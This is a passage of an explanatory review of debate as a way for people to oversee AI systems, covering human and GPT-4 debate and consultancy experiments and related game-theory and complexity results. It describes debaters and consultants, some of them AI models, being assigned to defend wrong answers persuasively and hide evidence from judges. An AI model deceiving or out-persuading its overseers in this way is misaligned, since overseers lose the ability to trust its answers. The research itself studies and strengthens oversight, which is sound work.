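The differences between the rows are harder to interpret. Parrish and colleagues expected text-only judges to do worst on questions that had already fooled hurried readers, since the judges faced almost the same task, but the judges did best on those questions. The researchers suggest that having more time and only two answers to search for made the task easier, but they admit that this doesn't explain why these questions were the easiest. Luck may be part of the reason. Three out of five people sometimes fall for a decoy because those five were careless, and a new group will do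 better. A decoy that impresses people who have read the whole story is more likely to be a good one.

The last row is also where snippets raised accuracy most (9.8 points) and arguments lowered it most (4.6 points). Perhaps a clever writer can defend a decoy well when it also tempts careful readers. Parrish and colleagues think this unlikely, because judges did worse on these questions in all three conditions, and the disadvantage was no larger with arguments than without. That is true when judges who saw arguments are compared with text-only judges, but not when they are compared with judges who saw snippets. Accuracy in the last row was 4.0 points below the first row with arguments and only 1.0 point below with snippets. The row contains at most about half of the questions and probably fewer, so this could be noise, but it is the best hint in the data that skilled writers can make judges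 less accurate.

### How large a benefit could have gone unnoticed?

Parrish and colleagues say they see no clear effect of the arguments, but they report no significance test or margin of error for the main comparison. A rough calculation gives an idea of the uncertainty.

The released data cover 1,472 questions with three judges each, or about 4,400 judgments in each condition. If all of these were independent, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 2 points. They aren't fully independent, because a confusing question can mislead all three of its judges. The most cautious correction is to count each question as a single observation, which gives a margin of about 3.3 points.

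Even using the cautious figure, the benefit of the snippets is larger than the margin of error. The effect of the arguments on accuracy could be anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about six. A five-point gain would have been hard to miss, but it is much less certain whether the arguments had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

The calculation applies only to the average over all questions. Arguments might help with one kind of question and hurt with another, and the two effects could cancel. Accuracy fell in all three rows when the questions were sorted by type of decoy, so that breakdown shows no sign of cancellation, but there is little reason to expect the type of decoy to determine whether arguments help. A quotation can probably settle a question about what a character did more easily than one about the mood of the story.

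The result also doesn't show how arguments would affect judges in other circumstances. A judge with an hour to spare, or one who can't open the text at all, might benefit more from an argument than a crowdworker who can search the text and wants to move on to the next task.

### What swayed the judges

The arguments did influence judges, who favored longer ones. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges chose its answer 1.2 percentage points more often than text-only judges did. The maximum length was about 85 words, so a full-length argument should win about five points more often than one half as long. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so this preference changed judges' verdicts without making them more accurate.

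Judges also favored the side with more snippets. Each additional snippet raised the rate at which they chose an answer by 4.2 points in the full debate and by 2.8 points when there were no arguments. Counting quotations could be a sensible shortcut for a hurried judge if right answers tend to have more passages in their favor. But it is easy to exploit, because a writer defending a wrong answer can add quotations that only sound relevant.

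Parrish and colleagues looked for words that might reveal a liar or persuade judges, and found none. In arguments for the right answer, the most common words were ones like "earth", "ship" and "planet", whether the argument had persuaded all three judges or none. This is mildly reassuring about the experiment, because if judges could have spotted liars by their vocabulary, the debate would have appeared to be helping them.

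Judges improved by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, and by about the same amount in every condition. If practice had taught them to recognize bad arguments, they should have improved most in the full debate, where they had arguments to practice on and found out after every answer whether they had been fooled. More likely, they got used to the task or got better at searching the text.

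Skill at searching may also explain much of the variation between individual judges. Judges who did well with the text alone also tended to do well in the full debate (a correlation of 0.43). Parrish and colleagues think some people are better at guessing which words to search for.

### Why didn't the arguments help?

Time pressure does not seem to explain the result. In the pilot, some judges complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, so Parrish and colleagues tried 90 seconds and then 120. Accuracy barely changed, and was if anything slightly lower at 120 than at 90. The extra time helped most when judges had no snippets or arguments to read. In the main experiment, most judges answered before time ran out, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate.

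This is good evidence that the time limit wasn't the problem, but judges may have hurried anyway. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments, although two full-length arguments take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. So many judges must have either skimmed the arguments or read them instead of the story. If they did the latter, the arguments took attention away from something more useful, which could explain why accuracy dipped.

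The pay gave judges a reason to hurry. Parrish and colleagues estimate that a judge who was right 65% of the time would earn $16.40 an hour. At that rate, 30 seconds are worth almost 14 cents, so spending another 30 seconds on a debate would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of earning the 40-cent bonus by at least 34 points, assuming another task was waiting. Raising the time limit does not change this incentive. The group's next experiment, which used a different pool of judges and allowed five minutes per judgment, also found no benefit from arguments.

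Mistrust is another possibility. Parrish and colleagues surveyed the judges who had done at least ten tasks in each condition, and 91 of the 102 replied. Of these, 51 had chosen to use the arguments. Another 21, nearly a quarter, mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, either from the start or after too many had misled them. The other 19 gave answers that were hard to classify.

However, judges ignoring the arguments cannot have hidden a large benefit. If 23% of judges ignored the arguments and the rest gained five points of accuracy from them, average accuracy would still have risen by almost four points, but it fell. Judges who said in the survey that they read the arguments were also no more accurate in the full debate than judges who said they ignored them, whereas judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. This doesn't prove that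 reading the snippets improved accuracy, because careful judges may have been more likely to read them. But carefulness should have made argument readers appear more accurate too, and it didn't.

Parrish and colleagues find the mistrust logical and perhaps even desirable, since half of the arguments were misleading. But they had not intended for people to ignore the arguments altogether. They ask whether it is a mistake to build a system that deliberately gives people false information along with true information. They reply that AI systems already give people false information, and that it may do more harm when nobody has warned them.

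The remaining explanation, and the one Parrish and colleagues emphasise most, is that the two arguments were independent. They can't test this with their data because no condition included replies, but the attention check results are consistent with it. Judges were good at rejecting material that belonged to a different question, which is easy to spot. They were much worse at rejecting an argument that addressed the right question but misused a real quotation, which is where an informed opponent would help most. The explanation is plausible, but judges again did no better when the group added a round of counter-arguments later that year.

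In the online post *A Small Negative Result on Debate* and his replies to readers, Bowman (2022), a co-author of the experiment, puts more emphasis on the judge. He thinks single-turn debate needs an extremely careful judge, which the time limit didn't allow. A longer debate might be more forgiving, especially if the judge can influence its course. When a reader asked whether a question with good arguments on both sides is just a bad question, Bowman replied that people with unlimited time mostly get the questions right. One of the arguments is usually quite misleading, but hurried judges can't reliably tell which.

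Beth Barnes, who had run her own debates about short stories, described a different obstacle in a comment on the post. When the question is whether a text implies something, debaters often don't know why they believe it does, because their impression comes from style and word choice rather than from a sentence they can point to. The evidence may also be spread over many weak quotations. An honest debater then has to judge how strong each one is and explain that they add up, and three snippets and 500 characters leave hardly any room for this. Barnes guessed that Parrish and colleagues had run into a simpler problem, which was that their debates were too short.

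### Why the result is only weak evidence against debate

Parrish and colleagues tested only one argument per side, written by freelancers and read by hurried crowdworkers. The researchers call the experiment a case study and don't regard it as strong evidence against debate in general. They still expect explanations to help people with some tasks. Bowman takes the result as only a "very slight update" towards thinking that debate will be hard to use in practice.

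The judges' access to the text is another reason for caution. Judges who saw only the text were already right about two times in three, so the arguments had less room to improve accuracy than in later experiments that hid the text. Bowman also describes reading time as a stand-in for expertise, but a judge who lacks expertise can't make up for it with a keyword search.

The test favored debate in one respect, because it used skilled, well-paid human writers. The group eventually wanted people to answer such questions without anyone having to read the text, but Bowman explains that they began with human writers because the language models of the time handled long texts badly. If even these writers couldn't help the judges, there was little reason to expect a model to do so under the same rules. The failure is therefore informative about the rules, and better AI writing would not obviously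 fix it.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, welcomed the result in a comment. He thought debate research badly needed tasks on which simple protocols fail, and that this looked like one. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated. If they could not, he wrote, that would be a significant update about debate or human reasoning.

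Bowman had a more modest hope. He accepted that debate would sometimes fail to reach the right answer. He wanted to know whether it usually succeeds on large families of questions, and whether it fails gracefully, meaning that every debate ends in either a correct verdict or a draw. Debate that fails gracefully could be very useful even with mediocre accuracy, because someone else can look into the draws. But the judges in this experiment had to pick a side rather than declare a draw, so their overall accuracy doesn't show whether debate can fail gracefully.

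### The released dataset

Parrish and colleagues published 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, together with the snippets and the judging results. Each question comes with a pair of arguments, one defending the correct answer and one defending a wrong answer. They left out questions that later turned out to be ambiguous and arguments about texts in QuALITY's test set, whose answers are not public.

Parrish and colleagues eventually wanted to train language models on such data to argue for an answer and cite the evidence for it. Because 14 people wrote the fewer than 3,000 examples, a model might pick up those writers' habits. All the writers referred to their snippets in one of two standard ways, which the researchers had requested to make the format easier for a model to learn.

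The dataset is also useful to researchers who don't want to train a model. Writing the arguments is the slow and expensive part of an experiment like this, at roughly an hour and $25 per writer per text. Other researchers can now skip that step and show the same arguments to more patient judges or to AI models, or hide the story and show only the snippets. The group itself reused the arguments in its next study, hiring new writers to attack them.

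The judging results can also help answer Bowman's question about graceful failure. Three people judged each question in each condition, and their agreement is a crude measure of how clear the debate seemed. If unanimous verdicts were right more often with arguments than without, the arguments would have helped people judge when to trust a verdict, even though they didn't raise average accuracy. If they were wrong just as often, a debate that seemed clear would have been no safer to rely on.

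## What happens when the judge cannot read the document at all?

The judges in the 2022 experiment could search the story themselves for a minute and a half. In two later experiments, judges saw only what the debaters quoted from the story. In both, judges were more accurate after hearing two opposing human or AI debaters than after hearing a single adviser. But these debates also ran for several rounds and had stronger debaters and more patient judges, so the hidden text is only one possible reason for the better result.

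### Student debaters who also judged

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

The judge first read the question and said how likely each answer seemed. Each debater then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, so the first round was in effect a single-turn debate. After that, the judge could stop or accept a small penalty for another round. In each new round the judge could ask questions or say what was still unclear, and the debaters replied to the judge and to each other. The judge saw the two speeches only once both were ready, because liars tended to take longer and the delay could have given them away.

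Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they decided, and leaderboards ranked people by their average score in each role. A judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is their final probability for the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds they requested. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. One who asks for two more rounds and ends up 95% sure scores −0.17 if right and −4.42 if wrong. This rule rewards honest probabilities and punishes overconfidence. The penalty for continuing is small, so a judge who is 90% sure should request another round if it will raise that to 92%. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the debater's answer.

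Consultancy worked the same way but with one adviser, who could write and quote twice as much per round so that the judge had as much to read as in a debate.

### 84% against 74%

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, some with people as advisers and some with GPT-4. The judges were always people.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
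| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). With this many sessions, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because data collection began in February 2023 but the researchers devised consultancy only in June. As a result, the mix of people differed and judges had practised more on debates. Adjusting for which judge decided each case leaves the result just significant (p = 0.049), but doesn't remove the effect of practice.

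Judges did better with debates even though debates revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average (roughly 170 words) compared with 5.8% for consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with quotations.

Judges reached the wrong verdict in 40% of the consultancies in which a person defended the wrong answer. This rate can be lower than guessing would produce because a dishonest consultant can't leave the judge guessing just by staying silent. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, so a refusal to produce evidence suggests that the answer is wrong, and the consultant has to say something plausible.

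GPT-4 was bad at this. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended a right one. Its lies were clumsy enough to reveal the right answer, and it could not fully convince judges that it was being honest when it was. It was also a poor debater. More than a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much worse at engaging with its opponent's arguments.

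Michael and colleagues take their results as a sign that more skilled advisers make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. When people replaced GPT-4 as the advisers, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. But neither change is statistically significant, and two kinds of adviser are too few to establish a trend.

### How the judges went wrong

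Each of the two human conditions had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so a single verdict accounts for roughly four percentage points in the figures below.

In 52% of the consultancies that the judge decided wrongly, the judge never got the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. To counter this, judges began asking for passages from the beginning and end of the story, or for a few more lines around a quotation. They also argued for the other answer and watched how the consultant tried to disprove it. Dishonest consultants learned to reply that the story contained no evidence for the other side, or to act cooperative when the judge grew suspicious.

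In a debate, the opponent can simply quote the missing passage. Honest debaters often failed to do so, and this remained the most common fault in the mistaken debates (the 46% mentioned earlier). In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. In 21%, the honest debater didn't respond to the other side. (A debate could have several of these faults.)

In a quarter of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped after one round, effectively deciding a single-turn debate over a hidden document. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate before anyone could answer the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait one more round in both situations, which seems sensible. However, these figures cover only the mistaken debates, so they don't show whether stopping early was riskier. If a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one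 round, stopping then was no riskier than going on.

The judges were also too sure of themselves. When they were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

### The same test with AI debaters

Khan and colleagues used AI models as the debaters. In their main comparison, both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Debates lasted three rounds. The debaters wrote at the same time in each round, and from the second round on they could respond to each other's earlier arguments. Each argument could have up to 150 words, or 300 in consultancy, so transcripts in both formats had at most 900 words.

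| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The AI judge was also GPT-4-Turbo. It answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between its accuracy with no information about the story and its accuracy with the full text. Consultancy barely helped the AI judge. It helped human judges much more, so adding an opponent to the single consultant raised their accuracy by only 10 percentage points, compared with 22 for the AI judge.

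The human result is statistically stronger than the one from New York University. Twenty-one paid annotators made 953 judgments, and debate beat consultancy both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they asked questions along the way (p = 0.048). The judgments concerned only 47 questions, but Khan and colleagues had also run seven smaller experiments with other questions while refining the procedure. Accuracy in debates with finished transcripts ranged from 86% to 92% across all the experiments, and debate beat consultancy whenever they tested both.

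Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. On the other 35%, they must have been right about 77% of the time. This is some evidence for the graceful failure Bowman hoped for after the 2022 experiment. The AI judge was overconfident, so its confidence would be less useful for deciding what to check.

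Khan and colleagues also reviewed the 161 wrong human verdicts. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often leaving out one that clearly settled the matter. These were also the two leading faults with human advisers, but both were more common here.

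Debate may look more effective than it is because the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which revealed the correct answer to the judge. They presumably did this because they had been trained to be honest. Khan and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the instructions and choosing tempting wrong answers, but they caution that debate may work differently with models that are willing to deceive.

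### Quotations without arguments

The program that verified the AI debaters' quotations required them to match the story exactly, except for punctuation and capital letters. It checked only what the debaters had marked as a quotation. Misquotations stayed in the transcript with the label "unverified", so a debater could attack an opponent's misquotation in the next round.

The labels work only if the judge heeds them, and AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

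To see how much the quotations mattered, Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in three versions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The advisers could only argue in one version, only quote in another, and do both in the third. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because an adviser with the wrong answer could make things up. It was most accurate with quotations alone. Letting advisers add their own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because people would find a bare list of quotations unnatural.

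The crowdworkers in 2022 also did best with snippets alone, although the loss from adding arguments was small enough to be chance. So the experiment that found no benefit from arguments and the one that found a large benefit from debate agree on the one comparison they share. In both, most of the help judges got came from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. However, this experiment didn't test quotations alone on people, who may depend more than GPT-4-Turbo did on an explanation of why a passage matters.

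### More persuasive debaters, more persuasive consultants

An AI system that learns to win debates will become more persuasive, which could make the judge either more accurate or easier to fool. Khan and colleagues tested this by making debaters more persuasive without retraining them. Their main technique was best-of-*N* sampling, in which the model writes, say, 16 versions of its argument. A second model, which hasn't read the story, estimates how likely each version is to persuade a judge, and the debater uses the version with the highest estimate. Nobody tells either model which answer is correct.

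Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying strength from several AI models and ran a tournament to give each one an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself about a new set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

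Consultancy went the other way. With more optimisation, consultants defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones, and judge accuracy fell.

Part of this contrast follows from how the two procedures work. Suppose judges believe 90% of honest consultants and 40% of dishonest ones. They are then right about 90% of the honest consultants and 60% of the dishonest ones, for an average accuracy of 75%. If both kinds become more persuasive and judges believe 95% of honest consultants and 60% of dishonest ones, accuracy falls to 67.5%. In a debate the judge can believe only one side, so both can't become more successful at once. This doesn't guarantee that persuasion will favor the truth. It did here, perhaps because the story contained better quotations for the right answer and stronger debaters were better at finding them. Stronger debaters did use longer quotations and more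 verified ones.

The best predictor of a debater's rating was which AI model it used, and better models presumably read more carefully and argue more persuasively. But accuracy also rose when the same model chose from more versions of its argument, which is better evidence that persuasiveness itself helps.

The finding held only partly for human judges. As expected, they were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with those two, even though one was far above the other in the AI judges' ratings. AI judges and people are apparently persuaded by somewhat different things.

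### Why the result differs from 2022

| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the text | All of it, for 90 seconds | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Comparison | Text alone; text with snippets | Consultancy | Consultancy; question alone |
| Length | One argument each | Until the judge stops | Three rounds |
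| Judge's questions | None | In every round after the first | In one of two versions |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters | AI models |
| What rewards persuasion | Cash bonuses, larger for wrong answers | A leaderboard | Selection of the most persuasive draft |

Michael and colleagues warn that the 84% accuracy in 2023 and the roughly 70% in 2022 aren't comparable, so the 14-point difference can't simply be credited to the new design. The two studies used different questions. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, which makes a confusing question less likely. They also removed questions that a sentence or two could settle, which makes debates harder. Parrish and colleagues deliberately included wrong answers that had tempted people who had read the whole story.

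The comparisons were also different. The 2022 test was whether arguments help a judge who can already skim the text and see snippets, while the 2023 test was whether two advisers are better than one. The same procedure could produce both results. The 2022 debates might have beaten consultancy, which wasn't tested, and the 2023 debates might not have helped a judge who could already search the story.

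Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for their better result. The text was hidden, so judges had to pay attention to the debate. Judges could ask questions. And because another round was always possible, debaters had to worry that someone would expose a lie.

The experiment with AI debaters casts doubt on two of these. Human judges who asked questions were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript, and an AI judge did slightly worse when it could ask. The debates also had a fixed length, so debaters faced no reply after the last round, yet debate still beat consultancy. Neither point is conclusive, because questions and the threat of another round may matter more when the debaters are people.

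That makes the hidden text look important, but neither experiment isolated its effect. A direct test would show the same debates to two groups of judges and give only one group the story. No one varied the debaters' incentives while keeping the rest of the design fixed, either. Debaters' skill has been tested better, at least among AI models, and Khan and colleagues also varied the number of rounds.

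Hiding the text could also make a procedure look better without making it more useful, because almost any honest quotation will help a judge who has no information. The 28-point gain over human judges who saw only the question and answers is therefore weak evidence for debate in particular. The case for having an opponent depends on the comparison with consultancy.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

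Michael and colleagues deliberately made the consultant an unusually bad adviser, one who has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, training will reward answers that merely sound true. Consultancy is meant to represent the worst case of this problem.

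Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should compare debate with a stronger alternative, in which the AI system chooses which answer to defend and its choice becomes the final answer. Training rewards the system according to how convincing the judge finds its case. If the truth is easier to defend, even a system with bad intentions will learn to choose it, because that earns the most reward.

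Roger thinks this could beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose the case for the true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but judges' reactions vary a lot. If the average difference is a fifth of the standard deviation of each side's convincingness, a judge comparing the two cases picks the true answer only about 56% of the time. An adviser who can't predict how the judge will react, but knows that true answers do better on average, should choose the true answer every time. There is some evidence that erratic judging matters. Khan and colleagues found that pooling several people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, although some of the gain may come from variation in the debaters.

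In his example, Roger assumes that putting the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either is, which he calls somewhat unrealistic. A commenter on the post objected that the comparison is the whole point of debate. Someone who knows little mathematics might accept a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational, or a plausible argument that it is irrational, if they saw only one, but would have to choose if they saw both. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AI systems, but thought that only experiments could show when this begins to matter.

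Another commenter, who had worked on the consultancy experiments, defended the even split as a way to measure how much information a procedure gives the judge. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by believing everything, without supervising the adviser. Starting from 50% makes the procedure's effect easier to see. The commenter didn't recommend using an adviser who is right only half the time in practice, and pointed out that debaters could choose their answers too, so open consultancy is fairly compared only with an equally open debate.

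## Does it help to let the two sides answer each other?

In theory it does. Economists and computer scientists have both shown that a judge can settle more questions correctly when one side hears the other before speaking. But in experiments, giving untrained debaters more turns has barely changed judge accuracy.

### Two television channels

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied a judge who must decide a question that depends on five facts. Each fact supports one side or the other with equal probability, and the right answer is the side most of them support. Both debaters know all five facts, while the judge starts out knowing none and has time to look at only two. A debater can't lie and can only present facts that support their own side, much like a debater who may only show verified quotes.

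In one of their examples, two television channels have fixed schedules for the five weekdays, and an expert has written a report on each day saying which channel is better. Ann argues for channel A and Ben for channel B. There are 32 possible combinations of reports, and Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many lead to the wrong verdict when both debaters play as well as possible and the judge uses the best available rule.

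| Procedure | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Ann shows two reports and Ben says nothing | 4 |
| Ann and Ben each show one report at the same time | 5 |
| Ann shows one report, then Ben replies with one | 3 |

So hearing both sides at once is slightly worse than hearing only one, and allowing a reply is better than either.

A reply can correct a verdict. Suppose channel B is better from Monday to Wednesday and channel A is better on Thursday and Friday, so Ben should win.

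If only Ann speaks, the judge's best rule is to believe her when she shows two good days from Monday to Wednesday, or both Thursday and Friday. Anyone with three good days can do one or the other. But Ann can also do it here with only two good days, so the judge wrongly believes her.

If they speak at the same time, the best rule is that Ben wins if his day is next to Ann's, counting Friday and Monday as neighbours. To win, Ben needs to choose Wednesday if Ann chooses Thursday, and Monday if she chooses Friday. He has both reports, but he must choose one without knowing her choice, so the verdict is no better than chance.

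If Ben speaks second, he waits to see Ann's day, shows the right neighbour and wins.

However, a reply doesn't reduce the total number of mistakes if the judge keeps the neighbour rule. It corrects the verdict in five cases like this one, which used to be coin tosses. But in five others, Ann has three good days that are not in a row, so Ben can now always find a neighbour and win when he should lose. To get down to three mistakes, the judge needs an odder rule. Ben must answer Monday with Tuesday, Tuesday with Wednesday or Friday, Wednesday with Thursday, Thursday with Tuesday or Friday, and Friday with Monday or Thursday.

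A judge is unlikely to think of this. Glazer and Rubinstein also looked for the best rule that people could state in ordinary words. In their example of five cities, some in the Far East, that rule requires Ben to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. It gives seven wrong verdicts, more than listening to Ann alone. How much a reply helps therefore depends on how well the judge understands what it implies.

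People seem to infer something from which reply a debater chooses. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday or Thursday was the better answer to an opponent's report about Tuesday. About 69% chose Wednesday, although the two reports were equally informative. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, they explain that a debater who skips the closest counterexample seems to admit that it favours the other side. This is an inference from silence, like the one in the Mars story. But the students were choosing what to say, so their answers don't show that they would judge a debate well.

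Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that never produces a wrong verdict. Ann names three days on which she claims channel A is better, without proving anything. Ben wins if he can show a report that contradicts one of her claims, so the judge reads at most one report. If there are three such days, Ann names them and Ben has nothing to show. If there are fewer, at least one of her claims is false and Ben can prove it.

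This is closer to what people hope for from debate, because claims are easy to make and the opponent only has to refute one. It works only if Ben hears Ann's claims before choosing his report. In the case above, Ann has to lie about Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. If Ben had to choose his report without knowing which, he would catch her only one time in three.

A story is much messier than five reports, because one passage can outweigh ten others and debaters may overlook that passage. Glazer and Rubinstein say they are not offering a general theory of debate.

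### How much can each extra turn settle?

Irving and colleagues argue for replies using complexity theory, which classifies questions by the resources needed to answer them. They replace the human judge with an efficient program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They ask which questions this judge can answer with help from debaters of unlimited ability.

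The judge can settle the questions in a class called NP with one statement from one debater. These are questions where a "yes" may be hard to find but is easy to check. For example, a debater can show that a large sudoku has a solution by filling in the grid, and the judge can then check the rows, columns and boxes.

With a statement and a reply, the judge can settle questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob tries to name somewhere better. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice can win only by naming the best one, so the judge finds it without looking at the rest.

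Suppose Bob suggests Bali, and the judge prefers it. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply could change the verdict, and each extra turn takes the judge up another level of the hierarchy.

If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. One example is which player wins a game of Go under perfect play, with a limit on the number of moves.

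Irving and colleagues show how two debaters can settle a count of prime numbers by answering each other, and the same method would work on a hidden document. Suppose Alice says that the word "ship" occurs 40 times in a story of 5,000 words. She must also say how many are in each half. If the total is wrong, so is the count for at least one half, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two and gives new counts, and Bob again picks the false one. After 13 exchanges, they disagree about a single word. The judge has to check only Alice's additions and that one word. In a single-turn debate, Alice and Bob could each give a total and quote a few places where "ship" occurs, but the judge couldn't tell who had miscounted.

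A longer debate also doesn't have to give the judge much more work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any question of this kind has a debate in which the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript. That part grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a small fixed amount to inspect.

### Where does single-turn debate fit?

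*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines a debate as a series of rounds in which each side sends a message after reading only the earlier rounds. A debate with one round is therefore a single-turn debate.

The class of questions that an efficient judge can settle this way is called S₂P. *More on BPP and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Canetti, 1996) and *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP* (Russell and Sundaram, 1998) introduced it independently. A question belongs to the class if, whichever answer is true, the side arguing for it has one message that beats every message the other side could send.

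The plain version of the Mars story meets this condition because the yes side wins by quoting the landing if there is one, and loses no matter what the no side writes if there isn't. The version with five false landings fails it because the no side doesn't have room to rebut all five in advance.

S₂P lies between NP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. It contains NP because the judge can ignore one side. A statement followed by a reply can decide every problem in S₂P, because a message that beats every possible answer still wins if the opponent sees it before replying. Most complexity theorists expect the second level to be strictly larger than S₂P, but nobody has proved it.

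In practice, the length limit may matter more than the format. Complexity theorists let messages grow with the question, so a debater could rebut five or even fifty false landings in advance, which a writer limited to 500 characters can't do.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move, and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In the counting example, if Bob misjudged even once which half is false, Alice would get away with the lie.

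The debate also doesn't end when the judge feels sure. In the holiday example, the judge might feel sure after hearing about Bali, and again after hearing about the passport. Real judges do stop at such points, as some of Michael and colleagues' judges did after a single round.

### Parrish and colleagues add a second turn

The most direct test with people is the two-turn experiment that Parrish and colleagues published in October 2022. New freelance writers each saw a pair of opposing arguments from the single-turn experiment and wrote a counter-argument to one of them, adding more snippets if they wished. Parrish and colleagues told them to respond to that argument rather than just argue for the other answer.

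One question was about the main concern of an alien ship carrying a group of people away. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters who are after them. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The other side countered that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship explaining that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

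This is a good rebuttal, but half of it repeats a point from the opening argument for the right answer, that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer of that opening knew which answer the other side had to defend and had guessed what it would argue.

Parrish and colleagues chose their judges more carefully this time, hiring 32 people through Upwork for a pilot and keeping the 16 who did best. For each question, a judge made one decision after seeing the text and the opening material, and another after seeing the replies. Judges had five minutes per decision. In the pilot, they had typically needed about a minute for each set of arguments and two minutes for the text. A comparison condition had the same snippets but no arguments or counter-arguments.

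Judges answered on a seven-point scale, with "abstain" in the middle. At first, the payments favored abstaining unless a judge was at least 60% sure. But the judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues had expected, and some wrote in a survey that they disliked seeming indecisive. Parrish and colleagues then raised the threshold to 75% and reminded the judges that abstaining was much better than being wrong.

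| Payment scheme and material | Correct, before → after replies | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, snippets only | 74.8% → 74.8% | 17.1% → 17.5% | 8.0% → 7.7% |
| 60% threshold, snippets and arguments | 72.8% → 72.2% | 20.4% → 20.7% | 6.8% → 7.1% |
| 75% threshold, snippets only | 63.3% → 66.7% | 13.7% → 13.7% | 23.0% → 19.6% |
| 75% threshold, snippets and arguments | 60.6% → 64.7% | 13.3% → 13.3% | 26.1% → 22.0% |

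With the higher threshold, judges abstained less on their second decision and gave more correct answers, with no increase in wrong ones. But the improvement was almost as large for judges who never saw a counter-argument (3.4 points, compared with 4.1 for those who did), so it probably came from the extra snippets or the extra time. With the lower threshold, judges who saw counter-arguments did 0.6 points worse on their second decision, and the others did exactly as well as before. The wording of the counter-arguments therefore changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

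The opening arguments didn't help either. Excluding abstentions, judges with the lower threshold were right about 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without. With the higher threshold, the figures were nearly identical. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the second turn or the payment scheme on accuracy. Judging by their test statistics, they seem to have had complete data from only 13 judges, so they could have missed a gain of a few points.

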